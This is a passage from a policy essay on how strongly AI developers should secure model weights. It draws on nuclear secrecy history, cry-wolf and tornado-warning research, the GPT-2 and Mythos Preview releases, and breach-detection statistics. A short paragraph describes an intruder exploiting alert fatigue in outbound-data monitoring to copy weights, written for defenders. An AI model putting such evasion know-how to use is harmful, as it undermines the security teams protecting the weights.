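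In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) explained why the court was stopping a magazine from publishing an article. To the judge's knowledge, no American court had stopped publication in this way before. If the court wrongly ruled against the magazine, it would seriously restrict the freedom of the press, but people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. If it wrongly ruled against the government, the mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren called this a "disparity of risk". The argument for strong weight security by default has the same form, and it also claims that only one of the errors is permanent.

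Warren's comparison leaves out the probabilities. He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also requires a large, sophisticated industry and skilled scientists. The harm he found was that the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. That would be very serious, but far less so than annihilation, and a court should also consider how likely the article was to cause that harm.

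The two sides disagreed most about this last point. Morland's defenders said the information was already public. In an affidavit quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, scientists wrote that an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could reach the same ideas from public documents and general physics. The physicist Hans Bethe, whose affidavit the government submitted, wrote that the design was not in the public literature and that he believed scientists outside the weapons programmes did not know it. In the break-even formula, this is a disagreement about q, the amount by which a precaution lowers the chance of harm. If other countries could easily work out the design, suppressing the article achieved almost nothing, no matter how much harm the bomb could do.

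Warren replied that even a delay can be valuable, citing Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War. This is a good argument, and it also applies to model weights, since a theft often matters because it saves the thief months.

The magazine later asked the court to lift the ban. It argued that the ban was now pointless because new publications had made the article's three key concepts public, according to the second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The ban stayed in place. Then other newspapers printed the information, and the government dropped the case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according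 to *The H-Bomb Case*. The Supreme Court never decided whether the government may apply the born-secret rule to a private writer.

The lawsuit may even have helped a foreign weapons designer. Before the suit, a reader could not have known whether a freelance writer had understood the bomb correctly, but Warren then described the article in his published findings as more accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature.

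### What officials have measured and what they have guessed

The government budgets for secrecy, so part of its cost is on record. The figures come from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises government secrecy, and from the Moynihan Commission, which Congress created in the 1990s to study it. The figures cover guards, computer security and staff vetting as well as the work of classifying documents (Federation of American Scientists, 2010).

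| Year | Government | Industry | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion | $5.6 billion | Moynihan Commission |
| 2009 | | | $9.9 billion | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2017 | $18.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $19.9 billion | Information Security Oversight Office |

These amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and the 1995 figure leaves out the CIA. The estimates for industry are especially uncertain. A 1989 survey put industry's costs at $13.8 billion, nearly five times industry's 1995 figure, mainly because there was no agreed way to count them. The estimates of the government's own costs are probably more reliable. FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reports that those costs rose by 9% in 2017.

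The table shows the cost of protecting all classified information, including information that needs protection. Calculating the cost of over-securing would require knowing how much is secret for no good reason, which nobody has measured convincingly. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* (1997) collected several estimates, and Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information* (2004) reports another from Thomas Kean, who chaired the official inquiry into the 11 September 2001 attacks.

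| Who made the estimate | Share that did not need to be secret |
|---|---|
| ISOO, for more than a decade before 1997 | 1–10% |
| The Defense Department's inspector general, 1995 | No general excess |
| Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | About 90% |
| Rodney McDaniel, former National Security Council official | About 90% |
| Thomas Kean, 2004 | Half of the documents he had reviewed |

If costs were proportional to the number of secrets, the waste in 2017 would have been between $0.2 billion and $18 billion. The lowest estimates come from the offices that ran or supervised the system, and the higher ones from people with less reason to defend it. The commission thought that trying to find a precise figure might be futile. It did find clear examples, such as an intelligence agency that classified a memo inviting employees' families to visit, because the person who signed it worked under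 cover. The agency could have left out the name instead.

Releasing old secrets is expensive too. In 1995 the Energy Department estimated that it had 280 million classified pages. An experienced reviewer could check about 200 pages a day, and a second person then had to confirm each release. The National Research Council calculated that reviewing everything would take almost 9,000 person-years and cost about $900 million. The department had about 200 people with the authority to release documents, so the review would have taken them about 45 years, while other staff kept producing new secret documents. An official can classify a page in seconds, but the department then has to pay to guard it for decades and to review whether it should stay secret.

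### Secrets that did not reach the people who needed them

Secrecy also does harm that does not appear in any budget. The 9/11 Commission's *Unity of Effort in Sharing Information* describes information held by the National Security Agency that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, in January 2000. Other agencies could have had it if they had asked, but none did. People received information only if they could show a need for it, a rule that assumes someone knows in advance who will need what.

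The commission does not show that sharing this information would have prevented the attacks, and the problem came partly from separate databases and rivalry between agencies. But people can die when a warning is missed. OpenAI's rule about office conversations created a similar risk on a smaller scale, because engineers could not ask about a fault in a model if they did not know another team had found it.

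Scientific research suffers for the same reason. In 1970 a Defense Department task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz warned that classifying technical information "may easily do far more harm than good" by stifling criticism, as the Moynihan Commission recounts. Inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other beams compress a pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse, may be an example. Researchers hope to use it to generate electricity, but it shares some physics with the hydrogen bomb, and parts of the theory were still restricted in 1995. Magnetic confinement fusion, which holds the fuel in place with magnets, is less useful to a bomb designer, and the current rules presume that information about it is open.

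Scientists without security clearances could not check or extend the restricted work on inertial fusion, so secrecy probably slowed the field. It is hard to say by how much, because researchers also had to wait for more powerful lasers.

Classifying too much may also weaken the protection of important secrets. Employees who see a secret stamp on an invitation to a family day have less reason to take the next stamp seriously. The National Research Council therefore recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning very strict security for a few clearly defined subjects and little or none for the rest. The same reasoning favours protecting a model's weights more strongly than the ordinary documents and conversations around them.

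### Why the excess persists

Officials may lose their jobs or go to prison for releasing a dangerous document, but they rarely suffer for keeping a harmless one secret. The 9/11 Commission observed that nobody has to bear the long-term harm of overclassification. A member of the commission wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *When stamping 'secret' goes too far* that "all the incentives run toward secrecy".

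Suppose that releasing a dangerous document does the public 1,000 units of harm, and keeping a harmless one secret does 50. Release is then better for the public if the chance that the document is dangerous is below 50 / 1,050, or about 4.8%. Suppose also that the official who decides loses 100 units for releasing a dangerous document. The official's own threshold for release then depends on how much they lose for keeping a harmless one secret.

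| Official's penalty for needless secrecy | The official releases a document if its chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% (never, without certainty) |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% |

With no penalty, even a conscientious review almost always ends in secrecy. A small penalty of 5 is enough to make the official's choice match the public's interest, while a penalty of 10 would make the official release too much. A reward for openness would work the same way, and the National Research Council suggested including openness in the performance reviews of staff and contractors.

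The council noted that the "possibly irreversible consequences" of a wrong release reinforce the habit of classifying too much. Officials can repeat the original argument for secrecy at every later review, because a release is as permanent in the thirtieth year as in the first. An official who never weighs that permanence against the falling chance of harm will always find the argument convincing.

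Officials can also wait out reforms. New presidents have repeatedly rewritten the rules for ordinary secrets, and the Moynihan Commission found that some officials ignored changes they disliked in the hope that the next president would reverse them. Agencies had not fully carried out President Carter's plans for releasing documents when President Reagan cut them back. Some agencies also withdrew documents that others had released. History News Network describes a secret programme that removed about 9,500 documents from the open shelves of the National Archives and reclassified them.

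The commission proposed a law that would make secrets expire after ten years unless an agency renewed them for a stated reason. Nearly two decades later, Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) still lists overclassification among the government's "longstanding systemic issues".

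The government has relaxed nuclear secrecy when someone had a strong interest in disclosure. It released information about civilian reactors and fuel reprocessing largely so that companies could use it. Deadlines also helped. In June 1994 the Energy Department had 82 unanswered requests for documents from the 1980s, and the energy secretary promised to close them by the end of the year. Only two were still open by then, although closing a request did not always mean releasing anything.

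### Whether a company's security team would do the same

A company's security team has much the same incentive as the official. If thieves take the weights, people will ask who approved the weaker protection, but nobody is likely to blame the security team in particular if forty engineers lose two hours a week to strict rules.

But those engineers work for the same company and can complain to the same chief executive, who also wants to launch products. The historians and scientists who wanted nuclear documents had no such influence over the Energy Department. The chief executive has a financial reason to choose too little security, because much of the harm from a theft falls on outsiders. Whether the company ends up with too much or too little security depends on who has the authority to relax the rules. If the security team can veto any change, unnecessary rules will tend to accumulate,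 and if the product teams decide, they will probably drop useful rules too early.

Anthropic's changes to its scaling policy in 2025 and 2026 suggest that a company can loosen its rules much faster than a government can. This makes permanent over-securing less likely but offers little reassurance about under-securing.

A developer that needs classified contracts to reach SL5 could not relax the government's rules without the government's consent, and its staff might face criminal penalties for a leak. The nuclear record is a better guide to a developer in that position than to one that sets its own rules.

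The remedies also need changing before a developer can use them. Ten years is far too long to wait before reviewing the security of a model that open-weight models may match in six months. A review every few months would suit weights better, with one person responsible for both the risk of theft and the burden of the rules. It would be unwise to copy the Moynihan Commission's proposal for documents, under which protection lapses automatically if the review is missed, because a busy week could then expose a dangerous model.

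### What the secrecy protected

The system's defenders can point to some success. Warren found that in 1979, more than 25 years after the first American hydrogen bomb, nobody had published a correct description of the type of design the United States used. Only five countries had such a bomb at the time. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), an audit by Congress's watchdog, called the Energy Department's classification system effective and warned against weakening its oversight.

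It is hard to tell how much of this was due to secrecy. A country also needs factories, nuclear material and a fission bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all acquired hydrogen bombs despite the American rules. Secrecy probably delayed weaker countries more than strong ones. The evidence is also lopsided, because the public can see the harm secrecy does, while many of its successes are themselves secret.

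Secrecy did not stop a trusted insider. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the bomb the Soviets tested four years later was largely a copy. Fuchs acted before the 1946 Act, so his case is little evidence about the born-secret rule itself. But wartime Los Alamos was already among the most heavily guarded places in the country, and Fuchs needed the secrets for his work, so a rule about which information is secret could not have stopped him from passing it on.

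The Moynihan Commission observed that when one part of a secrecy system is weak, those in charge may compensate by expanding another. A developer could make the same mistake if it responded to the risk of a disloyal employee by further restricting everyone else's documents. This would slow the company down and leave the employee's access unchanged.

### How weights differ from a secret idea

The secret of the hydrogen bomb was an idea, and Morland's case showed how hard it is to control an idea. Model weights, by contrast, are a file that belongs to a company. Nobody can deduce their billions of exact values from public documents, although a rival can train a different model with the same capabilities. To protect the file, the developer has to control its own computers and staff, but it doesn't need a law that stops outsiders from thinking or publishing. Weight security therefore avoids the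 most objectionable effect of the born-secret rule.

Model weights are also harder to carry away than an idea. Fuchs could remember the main features of a bomb, but an employee cannot memorise a terabyte of weights. Limits on copying and outbound data can therefore stop some insiders whom no secrecy rule would stop.

The decision to relax is less final for weights as well. Once the government releases a document, anyone can copy it, and withdrawing it later will not recover the copies. A developer that moves a model from SL4 to SL3 accepts a higher chance of theft but does not publish the weights. If new tests look worrying a month later, it can restore the stronger protection, provided nobody has stolen the weights in the meantime and the necessary equipment is still there. Officials therefore had a better reason to hesitate over each release than a developer has over a cautious reduction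 in security.

Developers also have less to review, because each has a limited number of important models rather than 280 million pages. The extra harm from a stolen model usually fades much sooner than the danger from a hydrogen bomb design. The physics of the bomb is the same as in 1952, so an old design can still help a country that has none. Developers will therefore have good reasons to relax security much sooner than the Energy Department did.

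The nuclear comparison fits training methods much better, because these are ideas that researchers elsewhere may discover independently. A developer that applied the strictest rules to everything its staff know about training would risk the same delays and duplicated work as the nuclear laboratories, and its competitors might work out the methods anyway.

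## False alarms and lost credibility

A developer that reviews its security every few months will often conclude that a precaution was unnecessary. Such a precaution is a false alarm in hindsight, and so is a public warning about a danger that never appears. Repeated false alarms may lead staff to ignore the rules and outsiders to ignore the next warning. They may also make the developer look like a poor judge of danger, although a developer with excellent judgement would also raise many false alarms.

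### How many false alarms to expect

In the earlier example, strong security cost 40 and a theft cost 1,000, so the security was worth buying if its chance of preventing a theft was above the break-even probability of 4%. At exactly 4%, a developer that buys the security 25 times will spend 1,000 to prevent, on average, one theft, and the other 24 purchases will prove unnecessary. At 10%, it will need only ten purchases, costing 400, to prevent one theft on average, but nine of them will still prove unnecessary. Because a theft costs so much more than the security, a developer that follows this rule should expect frequent false alarms, and they do not show that the rule was wrong.

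If a developer acts on every danger it considers more than 4% likely, somewhat fewer than 24 of every 25 precautions will prove unnecessary, because some of those dangers are much more likely than 4%. If its estimates range evenly from 4% to 20%, they average 12%, and 22 of every 25 precautions will prove unnecessary.

Even a long run of false alarms is weak evidence that the estimates were too high. The last column of this table shows how many false alarms in a row would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the estimates were right.

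| Chance of danger each time | Share of false alarms | Chance that the first ten are all false | Run that casts doubt on the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24 in 25 | 66% | 74 |
| 10% | 9 in 10 | 35% | 29 |
| 25% | 3 in 4 | 6% | 11 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 5 |

The calculation treats the dangers as independent of one another. But successive models from one company resemble each other, and a mistake in one test can affect several of them, so a long run of false alarms is more likely than the table shows.

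However, a developer can't use this arithmetic to prove it was right. If the true chance of danger were 1% rather than 10%, ten false alarms in a row would happen 90% of the time instead of 35%. A developer that greatly exaggerates the danger can therefore have the same record as one that judges it correctly, and outsiders who see only the record have some reason to be suspicious.

### Experiments with shocks and icy roads

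Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He gave volunteers three successive warnings that an electric shock was coming and measured how their fear changed after false alarms. The effect was fairly strong and reliable. In some versions, volunteers could also protect themselves at any time during the three minutes before the shock. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that this timing explained how fear and protective action were related, so he put volunteers under time pressure in the next experiment.

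In a later experiment, reported in Bliss, Gilson and Deaton's *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. People in such experiments tend to respond in proportion to how likely they think an alarm is to be true. If a developer's alarms are right one time in ten, its staff should respond every time according to the break-even calculation, but people who behaved like this would ignore most of the alarms.

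In the experiment closest to a developer's decision, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the break-even probability of a freeze was 20%. The experimenters recruited 388 students and analysed the decisions of 354, each over 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. LeClerc (2014) gives these details in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

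Most students received advice from a computer. LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before the computer advised salting, which changed the number of false alarms and missed freezes. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1.00 means students followed the advice no more often than students without it would have matched it by chance.

| Computer advised salting at | Advice to salt that was a false alarm | Freezes missed | Trust | Compliance |
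|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 of 18 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 of 18 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 of 18 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 of 18 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

At a 20% threshold, the best possible advice was a false alarm almost two-thirds of the time. Students trusted the computer least when it gave the most false alarms, but they also stopped following it when it missed most of the freezes. Among students who received only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. So a developer may gain little by acting slightly less often to seem more reliable.

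### What tornado warnings have shown

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them a good test outside the laboratory. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004, controlling for factors such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more.

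*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reached a different conclusion. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and kept 4,049 of them after removing unreliable responses. In the respondents' own counties, 87–88% of warnings over the previous five years had been false alarms. The respondents guessed about 39%, and their guesses did not correlate with the true figure. The true figure also did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or other protective action. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with each additional percentage point in their guess raising the odds by a little under 1%.

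Both methods have weaknesses. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries but did not observe whether people took shelter, so something else about areas with many false alarms may explain part of the difference. Lim and colleagues relied on what survivors remembered and were willing to report. People who shelter often may also notice more false alarms, so their caution could be the cause of their higher guesses rather than the result.

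An earlier survey, which Lim and colleagues describe, may help reconcile the results. Joseph Trainor's team questioned 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings. As in the later surveys, people's beliefs about how common false alarms were did not match the local record, but those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. People may respond to false alarms without being able to say how common they are, so asking whether they still trust the warnings may miss the effect.

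Later summaries of the research conflict. Trainor's team wrote in 2015 that most research on hazards had found no cry-wolf effect on households. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings about hazards with many false alarms have become less effective over time. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a more recent experiment, says in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that much research "hints toward" people becoming more reluctant to respond.

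Overall, the evidence suggests that false alarms can weaken people's response but rarely eliminate it. A 29% increase in deaths is a serious harm, but the surveys suggest that people do not ignore tornado warnings altogether, even though three out of four are false alarms.

Missed dangers reduce trust as well. Lim and colleagues cite work by Joseph Ripberger's team, who found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the US National Weather Service. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters there later raised their threshold for issuing warnings, after which they gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes. A developer that keeps quiet to protect its reputation takes a similar risk, because the theft of a model it had called harmless would probably damage that reputation more than several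 unnecessary precautions would.

### When people tolerate false alarms

Advice works better when it includes the probability. When LeClerc's computer added the chance of a freeze to its advice at the 20% threshold, students followed the advice more often and made better decisions, lowering their average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. Trust also rose, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Advice to "apply salt" with no probability seems to imply that a freeze is coming, so a mild night looks like a mistake, whereas people told that the chance of a freeze is 25% should expect a mild night.

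Explaining the arithmetic was much less useful. In an earlier version of the experiment, students abandoned the advice after three nights on average. LeClerc then explained to some of them how the computer calculated its advice, and to others why following it would benefit them in the long run. Neither explanation increased trust or improved their decisions. A developer should therefore not expect the break-even formula to persuade staff to accept nine false alarms out of ten. It would do better to give a probability with each precaution it announces.

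People also react differently to a false alarm if they can see that the danger was real, for example from tornado damage in the next town. Some of the people Trainor's team surveyed regarded a tornado that changed direction as a near miss rather than a false alarm, although the National Weather Service would count the warning as false where no tornado arrived. After Israel's first public earthquake alert proved unnecessary, most people remained willing to follow such alerts. But they tolerated false earthquake alerts less than false missile alerts, perhaps because they had learned from a year of near-daily missile alerts that missiles do come. For a developer, the nearest equivalent of damage in the next town would be a theft at a competitor, or a serious attack by someone using an open-weight model of similar ability.

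The burden of complying probably matters too, but the evidence is less clear. LeClerc's students lost $1,000 of their budget with every false alarm and soon began ignoring the warnings. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes minutes, and Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude when no tornado came. But evacuating from a hurricane is expensive, and LeClerc cites field research finding that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would do so again.

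The public can also tire of warnings that come from people outside the developer. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* summarises Brenda Mackie's research on Australians in bushfire-prone areas. Their fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season, before they had received many official warnings, and then fell. Mackie connected this to unofficial warnings, such as media reports during the winter. A developer that has never raised a false alarm may likewise face an audience tired of predictions by journalists, campaigners and rival companies.

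### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known alarm about a model's weights was over GPT-2, a language model that anyone can now run on a laptop. OpenAI announced it in February 2019, with 1.5 billion weights and the ability to write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse, so it published only a much smaller version and called this decision an experiment.

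Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and others objected that they could not check its results. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates released a replica of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of free cloud computing. OpenAI published the original in November and wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version, with average scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10.

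GPT-2 was a false alarm in the sense that the widespread misuse people feared did not follow. But the precaution did little harm. It delayed one model by nine months, and OpenAI used the time to study misuse with outside researchers. OpenAI also relaxed the restriction in stages as evidence came in, which the argument for starting with caution requires.

OpenAI later concluded that it had worried about too narrow a danger. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), it reported that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, the next model. Their purposes were much more varied than the political disinformation it had mainly feared, and included advertising dubious medical products. The worry about misuse was reasonable, but OpenAI raised the alarm one model too early.

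It is hard to say how much credibility OpenAI lost over GPT-2. The phrase "too dangerous to release" became a joke among AI researchers, although OpenAI had said it was unsure whether the model was dangerous. Yet four years later, a US Senate committee invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about the risks of AI, and the senators took his warnings seriously. They may have forgotten about GPT-2 or cared more about ChatGPT.

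### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, was running Anthropic when it announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The accusation of hype soon returned. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an early reaction that the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. Any developer that restricts a model for safety faces this problem, because the restriction also prevents most people from checking whether it was necessary.

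A few outsiders, including AISI, could check the model's abilities. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI called it a step up from earlier frontier models, with a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Others remained unsure, including Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarming video about the model. He put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50%. His *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* gives both sides.

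In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined all the public evidence its researchers could find. It distinguished finding flaws in software from writing exploits for them, two skills an attacker needs.

The improvement in writing exploits was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, and that GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe when OpenAI released it. Epoch AI traced part of the belief that they were equal to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the version Anthropic's partners received. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy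 for both models to show the difference.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for using its model, Mythos Preview, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched its code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was probably better mainly at avoiding false reports and identifying which flaws mattered.

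A measured jump in ability therefore justified Anthropic's alarm, though the jump was perhaps smaller than its announcement suggested. It is much harder to establish whether the restriction prevented any attacks. If nothing terrible happens, sceptics can say the danger was never great, and Anthropic can say its partners repaired their software in time.

The alarm seems to have increased Anthropic's influence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that most policymakers had been hard to convince that AI needed more than a hands-off approach, and he calls Mythos Preview proof "beyond doubt" that models now matter strategically. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but other commentators noticed a similar change. Zvi wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that people had refused to believe earlier warnings and that "key people believe it now". The US government's June 2026 order cutting off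 access to two newer Anthropic models also suggests that officials took the danger of hacking very seriously. By then, Anthropic had more reason to worry about an excessive response than about disbelief.

### Public alarms and quiet upgrades

The warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview were public. A developer can also strengthen its security without claiming that a model is dangerous, so that outsiders have no failed prediction to remember. Anthropic came close to this in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 and announced the step only as a precaution. If later tests had cleared the model, the company would not have had to admit a mistake.

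The break-even formula can include lost credibility. Suppose each false alarm loses the developer future cooperation worth K, security costs 40, and a theft would cause a loss of 1,000. If p is the chance of preventing a theft, the developer should act when p × 1,000 is greater than 40 + (1 − p) × K. The break-even probability is then (40 + K) / (1,000 + K). The values of K below are invented.

| Credibility lost per false alarm (K) | Break-even probability |
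|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 200 | 20% |

If a developer loses 10 units of credibility from a quiet security upgrade and 200 from a public alarm, it should strengthen its security at a 5% chance of danger but may reasonably wait for stronger evidence before alarming the public. People who object that strong security by default will make developers look foolish are mostly thinking of public alarms.

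Nobody appears to have measured K for an AI developer. The tests of Mythos Preview measured what the model could do, and the stories about its reception are anecdotes. The idea that people would discount an AI company's next warning after a false one is an inference from research on weather and simple alarms. That research may not transfer well. Unlike the National Weather Service, an AI company may attract customers and investors by describing its product as dangerously powerful, so its audience has a reason to doubt its warnings even before the first false alarm.

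How large K is also depends on whose belief the developer needs.

| Audience | What the developer needs from them | What they lose in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | To follow the security rules every day | Time and convenience |
| Rival developers | To strengthen their own security | Money and perhaps their lead |
| Regulators | To share intelligence and set common rules | Political support |
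| The public | To support those rules and update their software | Usually little |

Staff matter most for protecting the weights, and they notice every security upgrade because they have to work under it every day. They can also often see for themselves that a model is unimpressive. If they come to regard the rules as a formality, someone will eventually approve a colleague's request for access without reading it. The developer can reduce this risk by telling staff the estimated probability that a model is dangerous, even when it is only 5%, and by removing rules promptly when the evidence allows.

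Rivals and regulators can't respond to a danger they haven't heard about, so they usually need a public or at least a shared warning. In the earlier three-developer example, each company gained much more from security if the others upgraded too. A developer that always stays quiet may keep its reputation but lose the chance to bring about common rules. A developer can instead show its evidence privately to officials and competitors first, or let a body such as AISI test the model and publish the result.

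An intruder can exploit false alarms by repeatedly setting off the monitoring of outbound data. The security team may learn to dismiss the alerts, and the intruder can then start copying the weights. The team therefore has to find out what caused each alert, even after a long series of harmless ones.

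## What a developer can learn when thefts go unseen

A security team can count its false alarms, but not the thefts it missed. Staff also notice the delays that security causes as soon as they have to wait for an approval. But a thief who studies the defences and gives up leaves no record that the defences worked, and one who succeeds may leave no trace either. The case for starting with strong security depends partly on learning more later. A developer can learn something about its model from tests, but it learns much less from experience about whether its security works.

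### What a quiet year shows

Suppose a developer thinks there was a 20% chance that an intruder would copy its weights during the past year, and a 30% chance that its team would have noticed the theft. The team noticed nothing. Over 100 years with these odds, an intruder would copy the weights in 20, and the team would notice 6 of these thefts and miss 14. The team would also notice nothing in the 80 years without a theft. So 14 of the 94 years in which the team notices nothing would include a theft, and the developer should lower its estimate only from 20% to about 15%.

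The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence:

Chance of a theft after a quiet year = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Here p is the chance of a theft before the developer considers the evidence, and d is the chance that the team would notice one. The larger d is, the more strongly a year with no detected thefts suggests that none occurred.

| Chance of noticing a theft | Chance of a theft after one quiet year | Chance of at least one theft after five quiet years |
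|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 15% | 55% |
| 60% | 9% | 38% |
| 90% | 2% | 12% |

The last column assumes the same 20% risk every year. With a 30% chance of noticing a theft, a developer should be more worried after five years without a detected theft than after one, because each year adds a new chance of theft and detecting nothing is only weak evidence that none occurred. An executive who claims five years without a theft can only know that nobody noticed one. The oldest stolen copies may no longer matter, though, if open-weight models have caught up.

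The developer also wants to know how good its security is. Suppose it thinks that thieves succeed in either 3% or 30% of years, and considers both rates equally likely. If its team notices 30% of thefts, the developer needs 26 years without noticing one before the probability of the higher rate falls below 10%. It needs 8 years if the team notices 90% of thefts, and 7 if it notices all of them. No developer can wait that long to choose a security level. For the same reason, the absence of confirmed thefts by foreign states is only weak evidence that security is good.

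### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes yearly figures on dwell time, or how long an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects them. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers its investigations during 2025.

| Type of intrusion | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All intrusions | 14 days (median) |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
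| North Korean IT workers | 122 days (median) |
| Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy spying tool | 393 days (average) |

The overall median had risen from 11 days the year before. The figures for espionage are more relevant to model weights, as are those for North Koreans who take jobs at foreign companies, since these workers are insiders. An intruder who stays for 122 days has time to copy a terabyte even at 10 gigabytes a day. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody discovered.

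Victims often learn of a break-in from somebody else. In 2025, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. A spy who has copied the weights has good reason to stay hidden, unlike an attacker who has to contact the victim to demand a ransom.

Late discovery makes a quiet year even less informative. The team in the example, which notices 30% of thefts during the year, might notice another 30% after it ends. If the next year brings no late discovery, the estimated chance of a theft in the first year falls from 15% to 9%. That revision is justified only if the developer still has the records needed to discover an old theft. Mandiant warns that many organisations keep records for just 90 days, which is too short to show how a year-old intrusion began. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also reports that some intruders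 hide in network equipment that has little storage and cannot run ordinary security software, so investigators find few traces.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential files for about a year before the company became suspicious. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), Ding copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, which relies on the indictment, reports that Google became suspicious around December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files. Ding told an investigator that the new files were evidence of work done at Google, and signed a statement on 8 December that all copies were gone. Later that month,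 Ding downloaded the earlier files to a personal computer and resigned.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. In August, the judge overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for stealing trade secrets, and described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing. If a disorganised thief could go unnoticed for a year and a half, a professional might do better. But a terabyte of weights leaving the network should be much easier to spot than the documents Ding took.

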